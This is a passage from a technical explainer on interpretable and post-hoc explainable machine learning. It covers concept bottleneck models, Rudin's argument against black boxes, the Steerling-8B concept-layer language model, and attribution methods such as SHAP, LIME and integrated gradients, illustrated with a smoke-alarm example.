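Here $d$ is the distance between the network's internal description of the new part and the prototype, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a distance of 3 scores only 0.1, so close matches dominate the sum. At the start of training, each similarity has a weight of 1 for the prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. Later training moves the negative weights towards zero, so predictions depend mainly on what an input resembles.

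A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has two stages:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}\; c \;\xrightarrow{\;\psi\;}\; y$$

The first stage, $\phi$, turns the input $x$ into scores $c$ for concepts that people have named. The second, $\psi$, predicts the answer $y$ from those scores alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the answer is a grade of arthritis. If $\psi$ is a weighted sum, a doctor can see how much each concept contributed to the grade. If a score indicates a bone spur that isn't there, the doctor can also correct it and get a new grade.

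Somebody has to do the extra work of labelling the concepts in the training images. Both designs also leave most of the computation opaque. A reader can check how the model got from "bone spur" to the grade, but not how it got from the pixels to "bone spur".

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. She reasons that if a separate explanation matched a black box everywhere, it would be a readable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the black box. Any explanation of a black box that people still need must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it matches the black box 90% of the time, users who can't identify the other 10% of cases can't fully trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.

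This applies to explanations meant to reproduce a whole model, but others describe only part of a model's behavior. For instance, the rule built into Gauffriau and colleagues' braking networks is true of every output, but it doesn't replace the network.

Rudin adds that opacity causes practical harm even when a model is accurate. The COMPAS program ignores how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to allow for this themselves. A judge who can't see the calculation may not know that the score leaves this out, or how much to adjust for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each defendant, while the short rule list needs only three. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

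People put up with these problems because they believe that accuracy requires complexity, which Rudin calls a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. A well-known chart from DARPA, a US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but it isn't based on data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data, a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset don't measure.

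Rudin's explanation for why simple models can do so well concerns what is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. It contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin θ of the best:

$$\{\, f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{best}}) + \theta \,\}$$

Limited data can't single out one model, so this set may be large. If it contains many models that work in different ways, it probably also contains a simple one. D'Amour and colleagues worried about having so many equally good models, but Rudin sees an opportunity, because engineers can choose one they can understand.

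The argument gives engineers a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't prove that they will find one. Rudin suspects that it holds in many fields, and supports this by saying she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Semenova and colleagues' 2023 work suggests that it applies best to noisy data, where much of the outcome is unpredictable, as with rearrest. Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS predicts rearrest correctly about 65% of the time, so the rule list only has to match a modest performance. People recognise pedestrians correctly nearly every time, so a simple model is much less likely to match a complex one on that task.

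A simple model can also be wrong, even when it fits the data. In the wet-runway data, the rule "a heavy aircraft adds 817 metres" is as short as "a wet runway adds 817 metres" and fits just as well.

Rudin acknowledges that finding the best interpretable model is a hard computational problem, and that experts have to decide what readable means for the task. Companies also have little reason to build such models, since nobody would pay for each use of three published rules. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would make sellers report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then at least see what they gain by accepting a black box, and nobody would have to settle the general dispute first.

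### Accuracy on tables and images

The evidence for Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Additive models with terms for some pairs of features did so about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for random forests, which average many decision trees.

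A broader comparison supports these cases. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, black-box models are improving. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported that TabPFN, a large network trained in advance on artificial tables, beat earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

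Networks with readable parts can also handle tabular data. Shreekumar and colleagues' prototype network averaged 97.33% accuracy over five computer security tasks, such as detecting malicious PDF files. But its prototypes are lists of numbers in the network's internal space, so showing them to an analyst would be pointless. The analyst instead sees a score for each feature, which is further from the network's computation than an image prototype such as a picture of a sparrow's head.

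The loss of accuracy is easier to see with images. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that their prototype networks for recognizing birds were up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes. In Koh and colleagues' tests on bird images, an ordinary network got 17.5% wrong, while their concept model got 19.9% wrong when its two stages were trained together and 24% when they were trained separately. On knee X-rays, the concept models did as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. People had chosen those concepts because doctors already use them to grade arthritis, so limiting the model to them probably excluded little that mattered.

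Whether a readable model is worth losing a few percentage points of performance depends on the errors that result. In London's screening example, a five-point difference meant 50 more missed patients. To make up for them, the readable model would have to prevent at least as many failures in some other way, for instance by letting doctors find a fault like the asthma term.

### A language model with a concept layer

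Text is harder still, because nobody could list in advance the few concepts it depends on. The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) described it in August. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues develop such models professionally, and in June *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced the company's platform built on Steerling-8B. The model isn't a safety-critical system, but it tests whether a model of this size can be explainable by design.

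A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, an ordinary network produces a list of numbers, $h$, and a final layer turns this list into a score for every token that could go there. Steerling-8B has a concept layer in between, which splits the list into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The part $\hat{k}$ comes from 33,732 named concepts, such as a topic or a tone. The part $\hat{u}$ comes from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model formed during training. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other two leave out. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of any token splits exactly into the same three parts. With invented numbers, a score of 9 for "insulin" might split into 4 from a concept labelled "diabetes care", 1.5 from other named concepts, 2.5 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder.

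People couldn't have labelled enough text to train this layer, so the company built a labelling program and ran it on more than a trillion tokens. In a small study, raters judged how well various labels fitted the words most typical of a concept. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and labels written by other people averaged 3.50.

Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the concept layer and compared how fast their errors fell as computing power grew. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays the same at every scale. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had reached the same conclusion from three model sizes. One reason to expect this is that the layer's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, from 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B.

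For this comparison, Madsen and colleagues list training compute from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a factor of about 50, although they describe the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B itself took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models, and there is no opaque model of the same size and training to compare it with. Madsen and colleagues also acknowledge that the smallest models have such a large concept layer for their size that they perform unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper.

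They also compare Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computing power:

| Model | Average score before instruction training | Average score after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
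| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B is about 10% below the other models' average before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, and about 26% below afterwards. It isn't clear how much of either gap comes from the concept layer, because Steerling-8B also had less computing power and its developers found mistakes in its training, including too little mathematics and code. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how an interpretable model would fare against the best current ones.

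### What the unnamed part leaves unexplained

According to Madsen and colleagues, 87.6% of the size of an average token's score comes through the concepts. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gave an earlier figure of over 84%. Both figures combine named and unnamed concepts, and three quarters of the concepts are unnamed, so the figures don't show how much of the model's behaviour the named concepts explain.

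Guide Labs tries to name the other concepts after training. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes finding the words that each unnamed concept promotes most and labelling the group. Some concepts are clear, such as one for British spelling. On the company's measure of coherence, though, the unnamed concepts mostly score between 0.20 and 0.30, and the named ones between 0.35 and 0.45. Labelling a concept after training is also a post-hoc explanation, which the design was meant to make unnecessary.

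The remainder has no labels. It is defined as whatever is left over, so the three parts always add up to the original $h$. In use, the concept layer therefore sorts the network's information without blocking any of it. During training, the developers randomly switch off some of the remainder to discourage the model from depending on it. They kept the remainder because a smaller model trained without it levelled off at about 31% accuracy, instead of 36%, on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense on which guessing scores 25%. Removing the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several tests, according to the release announcement. The two results are compatible, because a finished model may need the remainder less than one that is still learning.

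A commenter in a forum discussion titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training a layer to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the labelled concepts driving its decisions. When the developers added a concept's direction to the network's internal numbers, the average rating of how strongly the concept appeared in the text rose from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2. It rose to 1.25 after further training that included practice with such additions. The concepts therefore do affect the output, but these experiments don't establish whether a label describes everything that its concept does.

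Even a perfect label would explain only the last step. A reader may learn from it that "diabetes care" raised the score of "insulin", but not how 32 layers of ordinary network computed that "diabetes care" was present. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

### When an interpretable model is hard to interpret

Older model families, such as decision trees and rule lists, can also become unreadable as they grow. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,024 endings. A reader can still follow the ten answers that led to one prediction, but a certifier needs to understand the whole tree, which is too large to hold in mind. In a rule list, the fiftieth rule applies only if the 49 before it don't, so even one prediction may take a long time to check. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle only about seven items at once,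 and treats interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on the field.

Prototypes are easy to look at, but they can mislead because the network compares lists of numbers, which may record something other than what a viewer sees. A viewer shown two bird heads side by side assumes that the network compared their shape or colour. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem by altering a photograph imperceptibly so that a network matched a bird's belly to a prototype of a head. In another experiment, the similarity scores depended on traces of image compression that people hardly notice. A prototype network trained on the COVID-19 X-rays could likewise highlight a patch of lung because of its contrast, and a doctor would think the network had found disease.

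Concept models have a related problem called leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something other than the concept. Suppose that a knee model gives "bone spur" a score of 0.90 for images from one hospital and 0.91 for similar images from another. A doctor would read both as "probably a bone spur". If the second stage is flexible enough, it can learn to associate 0.91 with the second hospital and adjust the grade accordingly. The model would then be using the kind of shortcut that the concept layer was meant to expose. Mahinpei and colleagues described leakage in 2021.

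Engineers can prevent this kind of leakage by rounding every concept score to yes or no, or reduce it by training the second stage on the correct concept labels instead of the first stage's scores. Both methods can lower accuracy. Koh and colleagues' bird model misidentified more birds when its stages were trained separately, though leakage may explain some of the advantage of training them together.

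Steerling-8B's developers, facing the same choice, fed the correct concept labels forward early in training, then gradually let the model use its own scores. They also trained two versions of a smaller model, one in which correct labels replaced the scores half the time and one in which the labels were phased out entirely. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the words each concept promoted fitted its name. The average was about 3.7 when the labels were kept and 2.6 when they were phased out. The two versions performed equally well as language models, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed that the names fitted less well. The final model stopped using correct labels late in training, but its concepts still scored about 3.8, perhaps because they had already formed.

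### A test for inherent explainability

A model isn't necessarily explainable because it belongs to a supposedly interpretable family, since a long rule list can be unreadable and a prototype can mislead. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test that a regulator could apply to an individual model. They start by defining an explanation as a description for a stated audience and purpose, so a model may be explainable to a statistician but not to a patient.

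The developer draws the model as a network of calculations and divides it into parts. For each part, the developer must state what it does and give evidence, such as a mathematical derivation or an experiment that removes the part. The developer must then explain how the parts combine, again with evidence, until one explanation covers the whole path from input to output. A model passes this test if nothing is missing and the audience accepts the evidence. A model that fails may still be explainable, because somebody may find a better way to divide it.

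The requirement to explain combinations is the hardest to meet. In a weighted sum of 10,000 features, each part is easy to explain because each feature adds its weight times its value. But knowing that all 10,000 are added together explains almost nothing about the whole. Unless the features fall into meaningful groups, the model will probably fail this requirement, although textbooks call such models interpretable.

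Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's general practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of heart disease or stroke. Researchers derived it from the records of about 400,000 patients. Merry and colleagues explain each of its 12 inputs separately. They claim, for example, that each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8%, so the risk roughly doubles in ten years. They then combine the inputs into four groups, such as demographics and treatments, and the groups into a total.

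They argue that most fully connected neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, will fail. Even one with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and so about 10<sup>101</sup> possible parts. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a large number of candidates doesn't make a search hopeless. There are far more possible rule lists than CORELS could ever try, but it finds the best one in under a minute. The two-unit braking network is also fully connected, but it would pass because a patient reader can work out what both units do.

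The test also depends heavily on what the audience will accept, so two regulators could examine the same evidence and reach different conclusions. PREDICT is an easy case and doesn't show how regulators would handle a harder one. Merry and colleagues drafted the explanation of PREDICT with generative AI and checked it themselves against the published model. They suggest that readers who accept the explanation confirm that the method works, but they did not test whether doctors or patients understood it.

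Passing the test doesn't make a model safe either, as Merry and colleagues acknowledge, because the evidence concerns what the model does, not whether it is right. The pneumonia model could pass even before anyone edited it. "Asthma lowers the log-odds by 0.5" completely and accurately describes the model's asthma term, and a statistician could verify that without asking how the hospitals had treated patients with asthma.

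## How do post-hoc methods produce an explanation?

A post-hoc method explains a trained model without changing it. An engineer runs the model on altered inputs, or calculates how its output responds to small changes, and turns the results into scores, a picture or a sentence. The methods differ in how they define an input's contribution.

Suppose a plant has two smoke sensors and its alarm computes

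$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

Each of the two inputs is 1 if its sensor fires and 0 if it is silent. The output is 1, which sounds the alarm, if at least one sensor fires, and 0 otherwise. Suppose both sensors fire and an operator wants to know how much each one contributed. The formula is short enough to understand without a separate explanation, so each method's answer is easy to check.

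### Changing or removing one input

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the readings can take any value between 0 and 1, the alarm's gradients are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 1 - x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 1 - x_1$$

With both sensors firing, both gradients are 0.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients to explain image classifiers. Close to a given picture $I_0$, the network's score $S$ for a class is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the gradients are the weights:

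$$S(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A saliency map displays the size of each pixel's weight as brightness. The brightest pixels are the ones where a small change would affect the score most. One backward pass through the network gives the weights for all the pixels, so the method is very fast.

Occlusion makes larger changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered one part of a picture at a time and recorded how the output changed. Switching off sensor 1 in the same way gives

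$$f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

and switching off sensor 2 also gives 0. The scores of zero are correct, because the alarm would still sound if either sensor went silent. An engineer checking whether the alarm can survive the loss of one sensor needs exactly this result. It is less helpful to an operator who wants to know why the alarm is sounding.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the model near one input with a simpler model that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The program divides the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum $g$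 to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1z_1 + \dots + \phi_nz_n$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if a copy keeps part $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the fitted numbers $\phi_i$ are the explanation. The factor $\pi(z) = e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$ gives less weight to copies at a greater distance $D$ from the original, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. To keep the explanation short, the program also limits how many $\phi_i$ can be non-zero.

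The alarm has only four possible inputs. If all four count equally, the best fit is

$$g = 0.25 + 0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2$$

so each sensor scores 0.5. The fit is not exact. It gives 1.25 when both sensors fire, although the alarm's output is 1, because no weighted sum can reproduce the alarm's formula.

Giving less weight to distant copies changes the scores. Let $D^2$ be the number of sensors switched off, and let $w$ be the weight of a copy with one sensor off, relative to the original. Each sensor then scores $w/(1+w)$. With a width of $\sigma = 1$, $w$ is 0.37 and the score is 0.27. As the width shrinks, the score approaches 0, which is the score occlusion gives. The same alarm can therefore get any score between 0 and 0.5, depending on the chosen width.

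LIME can reveal a shortcut when the parts are meaningful. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on withheld posts. The explanation gave weight to "Posting", a word unrelated to either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. If a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, no selection of patches will explain the prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of copies adds uncertainty too, so a second run can produce different scores.

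### Dividing the output among the inputs

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, his method takes the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a baseline (a reference input chosen for comparison) and divides it among the input features. The features switch from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order of switching.

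If the alarm's baseline is (0,0), with both sensors silent, there are two orders:

| Order | Change when sensor 1 switches | Change when sensor 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1, then sensor 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor 2, then sensor 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whichever sensor switches first sounds the alarm, so each gets half the credit. For $n$ features, with $v(S)$ as the output when only the features in the set $S$ have switched, the formula is

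$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP values for Shapley values computed for a model. It showed that six earlier methods, including LIME, also explain a prediction as a sum of scores, and that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties. First, the scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output. Second, a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score doesn't fall.

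The equally weighted fit lacks the first property, since its numbers add up to 1.25 instead of 1. Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style fit produces Shapley values if a copy that keeps $k$ of the $n$ features has the weight

$$\pi = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The complete input and the baseline have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model at both. For the alarm, the constant term falls from 0.25 to 0, while each sensor's score stays at 0.5.

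An exact calculation needs $2^n$ runs of the model for a single baseline, where $n$ is the number of inputs. That is 32,768 runs for the braking network's 15 inputs but more than a billion for 30 inputs, so programs usually run only a sample of the combinations. Faster exact methods exist for models made of decision trees.

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explainability and certification. They found that practitioners commonly use SHAP because it is open source and easy to use, although the experts know of criticisms of the method and doubt its reliability.

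### Adding up gradients from a baseline

The plain gradient missed both sensors because the alarm's output no longer rises once both are firing. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

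From the baseline (0,0), both readings rise together from 0 to 1. When both equal $\alpha$, each gradient is $1-\alpha$, so each sensor scores

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5$$

The exact scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, so engineers can use the total to check the calculation. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Taking the gradient at the end of each of 20 equal steps gives each sensor a score of 0.475. The total is 0.95 instead of 1, so the calculation needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation network.

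Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for the alarm, but not in general. Suppose two pumps in series have capacities of 1 and 3 litres a second. The flow equals the smaller capacity, and the baseline is zero capacity for both. As the capacities rise from zero in proportion, the weaker pump always limits the flow, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each pump half, because neither produces any flow unless the other is also on. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

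They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to this claim, and gives four sets of conditions that each single out the method. These proofs can support the choice of a method, but they don't specify which baseline to use.

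### Heat maps from a late layer

Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, that records where its pattern occurs. Channels in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, while channels in late layers respond to larger ones such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines the channels of a late layer into one heat map.

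The calculation has two steps. The program takes the gradient of the score $y$ for the chosen class with respect to every position $(i,j)$ in channel $A^k$, and averages over the $Z$ positions to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

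The resulting map shows which regions of the image raise the score for one class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each class highlights the matching animal, whereas two older gradient methods produced nearly the same picture for both classes. The map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 by 14 cells, each covering about 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

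Grad-CAM can miss evidence for the same reason as a plain saliency map. The plant's alarm has no convolutional layer, but suppose a camera replaced its sensors and one channel had a left and a right position, each with the value 1 if it contains smoke. The alarm's formula combines the two values into the score. With smoke only on the left, the gradients are 1 and 0, the channel's weight is 0.5, and the map highlights the left. With smoke on both sides, both gradients are 0, so the map is blank.

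### The nearest input with a different output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The alarm stops only if both sensors are silent, so its explanation is "had neither sensor fired, the alarm would not have sounded". Unlike two scores of 0.5, this shows the operator that silencing one sensor isn't enough.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) search for an input $x'$ that has the desired output $y'$ and lies as close as possible to the original $x$. Their program minimises

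$$\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

and raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. The term $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of feature $k$ from its own median, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences also favours changing a few features over changing many. The formula doesn't suit every input. A smoke sensor is silent most of the time, so its MAD is 0 and the division fails. An engineer would have to use another distance, such as the number of sensors switched off.

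A decision may have several useful counterfactuals. Suppose a landing warning uses the schoolbook formula and sounds when the stopping distance exceeds 1,000 metres. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second on a wet runway needs 1,633 metres, so the warning sounds. It would not have sounded on a dry runway, or at a touchdown speed of 54 metres per second. The crew can't change the runway's condition, but they might be able to land more slowly. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals in such cases.

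Counterfactual explanations are harder to produce for images. Researchers also find adversarial examples by searching for the smallest change that alters a classifier's output, as with the altered image of a panda that was classified as a gibbon. A change that nobody can see is useless as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must be realistic as well as close to the original input, and that researchers don't yet know how to ensure this for images.

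A counterfactual can also show that a feature matters, but it can't show that a feature is irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that the network used it. Those for white students left race unchanged, even though the network was the same.

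### Directions that stand for concepts

People often want an explanation in terms of concepts rather than pixels or patches. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network that recognises doctors in photographs, where somebody might ask whether the concept "woman" affected the result. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) introduced a method for this called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Unlike in a concept bottleneck model, the concepts can be chosen after the network has been trained.

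An engineer collects examples that show the concept and others that don't, runs them through the network and records the numbers at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the direction $v$ in those numbers that best separates the two groups. If $a(x)$ stands for the layer's numbers and $h$ for the rest of the network, the sensitivity of a class score to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

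A positive $S$ means that moving the layer's numbers slightly towards the concept would raise the score. The usual TCAV score is the share of the class's examples with a positive $S$. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that uses the average of $S$ instead, and a statistical test that compares the concept with random images.

For the alarm, we can use the two sensor readings as the layer. Suppose sensor 1 is in the pump room and the concept is "smoke in the pump room". The concept's direction is then (1,0), and the sensitivity is $1 - x_2$. The sensitivity is 1 when only sensor 1 fires and 0 in the other two cases that sound the alarm, so the TCAV score is one third. This score summarizes all three cases, but the operator asked about one particular alarm.

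With the COVID-19 X-rays, an engineer could test the concept "side marker" by collecting images with and without markers. But the engineer would have to suspect the markers first, as with the detective networks.

### Why the scores differ

These are the scores for the same alarm with both sensors firing:

| Method | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Effect of a slight change in one sensor |
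| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | Effect of losing one sensor |
| Linear fit, four inputs weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average effect over all four inputs |
| LIME-style fit, σ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Average effect, mostly over nearby inputs |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Share of the change from silence, averaged over orders |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Share of the change from silence, as both readings rise together |
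| Shapley values, baseline (0,1) | 0 | 0 | Share of the change since sensor 2 was already firing |

Two programs can report importance values of 0 and 0.5 because they define importance differently. Each value is correct under its own definition, but an operator who reads both reports might think that one of the programs has a fault.

The last row also uses Shapley values, but with the baseline changed to (0,1). The alarm is already sounding at that baseline, so there is no change in the output to divide and both sensors get 0. Integrated gradients give the same result. Both baselines are reasonable. The baseline (0,0) suits someone asking why the alarm is sounding instead of silent, and (0,1) suits someone asking whether sensor 1 made a difference when sensor 2 was already firing.

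Changing the baseline can even reverse the sign of a score. The next table gives Shapley values for the landing at 70 metres per second on a wet runway, compared with three different landings on a dry one:

| Speed in the baseline landing | Baseline stopping distance | Credit to speed | Credit to the wet runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres per second | 417 metres | +600 metres | +617 metres |
| 60 metres per second | 600 metres | +325 metres | +708 metres |
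| 80 metres per second | 1,067 metres | −375 metres | +942 metres |

Speed matters about as much as the wet runway in the first comparison, and less than half as much in the second. In the third, speed shortens the distance because the actual landing was slower than the baseline.

Choosing a baseline for images is more contentious. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image because it contains no objects. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) object that a black baseline is almost always wrong for images, because dark areas can be evidence. The formula multiplies each score by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel scores 0 however much the network relies on it. In a chest X-ray, air-filled lungs are dark and side markers are bright, so a black baseline would tend to favour the markers even if the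 network used both. Sarpong and Commey suggest using a blurred copy of the image or an average image instead.

### When the inputs are correlated

One fixed baseline may not represent normal operation, so programs often average over many past inputs. To calculate the output with one feature "absent", they replace its value with values from those inputs. They can draw these values independently of the features that are present, or only from past inputs that match those features. The results can differ if the features are correlated.

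Suppose the two smoke sensors hang side by side, always agree and fire in 1% of the records. A technician then disconnects sensor 2, so the alarm computes $f = x_1$. Both sensors fire again:

| Readings the calculation keeps | Average output, independent sampling | Average output, joint sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sensor 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor 2 only | 0.01 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
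| **Shapley values for sensors 1 and 2** | **0.99 and 0** | **0.495 and 0.495** |

With joint sampling, sensor 1 is always firing when sensor 2 is, so sensor 2 gets half the credit even though it is disconnected. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what each reading reveals about the output, but misleading for someone who wants to know which readings the software uses. Likewise, in the imagined data where only heavy aircraft land on wet runways, joint sampling would give half the credit to the wet runway even if the network used only the aircraft's weight, which would partly hide the shortcut.

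Independent sampling has a different weakness, because it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. In the alarm example, it tries one sensor firing and the other silent, although the sensors always agree. For an aircraft, it might try zero speed at 40,000 feet. Such inputs lie outside the operational design domain, but the network's outputs for them still affect the scores.

Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing dispute over sampling. Janzing and colleagues recommend independent sampling for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues prefer joint sampling for managing financial risk, because the impossible inputs created by independent sampling can produce implausibly large scores. Joint sampling also requires a second model of how the features depend on each other, and that model needs checking too. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with joint sampling but assume independence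 to make the calculation practical, so a reader can't tell from the term "SHAP value" alone which kind was calculated.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Work for one explanation | What somebody must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | The output to explain |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One run per part removed | The parts and what replaces them |
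| LIME | Outputs only | Often thousands of runs | The parts, what replaces them and the width |
| Shapley values | Outputs only | $2^n$ runs, or a sample of them | The baseline and how to fill in absent features |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | The baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and a convolutional layer | One forward and part of one backward pass | The layer and the class |
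| Counterfactual | Outputs, though gradients speed up the search | Varies with the search | The desired output and the distance |
| TCAV | Weights and one layer's numbers | A run per example and a gradient per member of the class | The concept, its examples and the layer |

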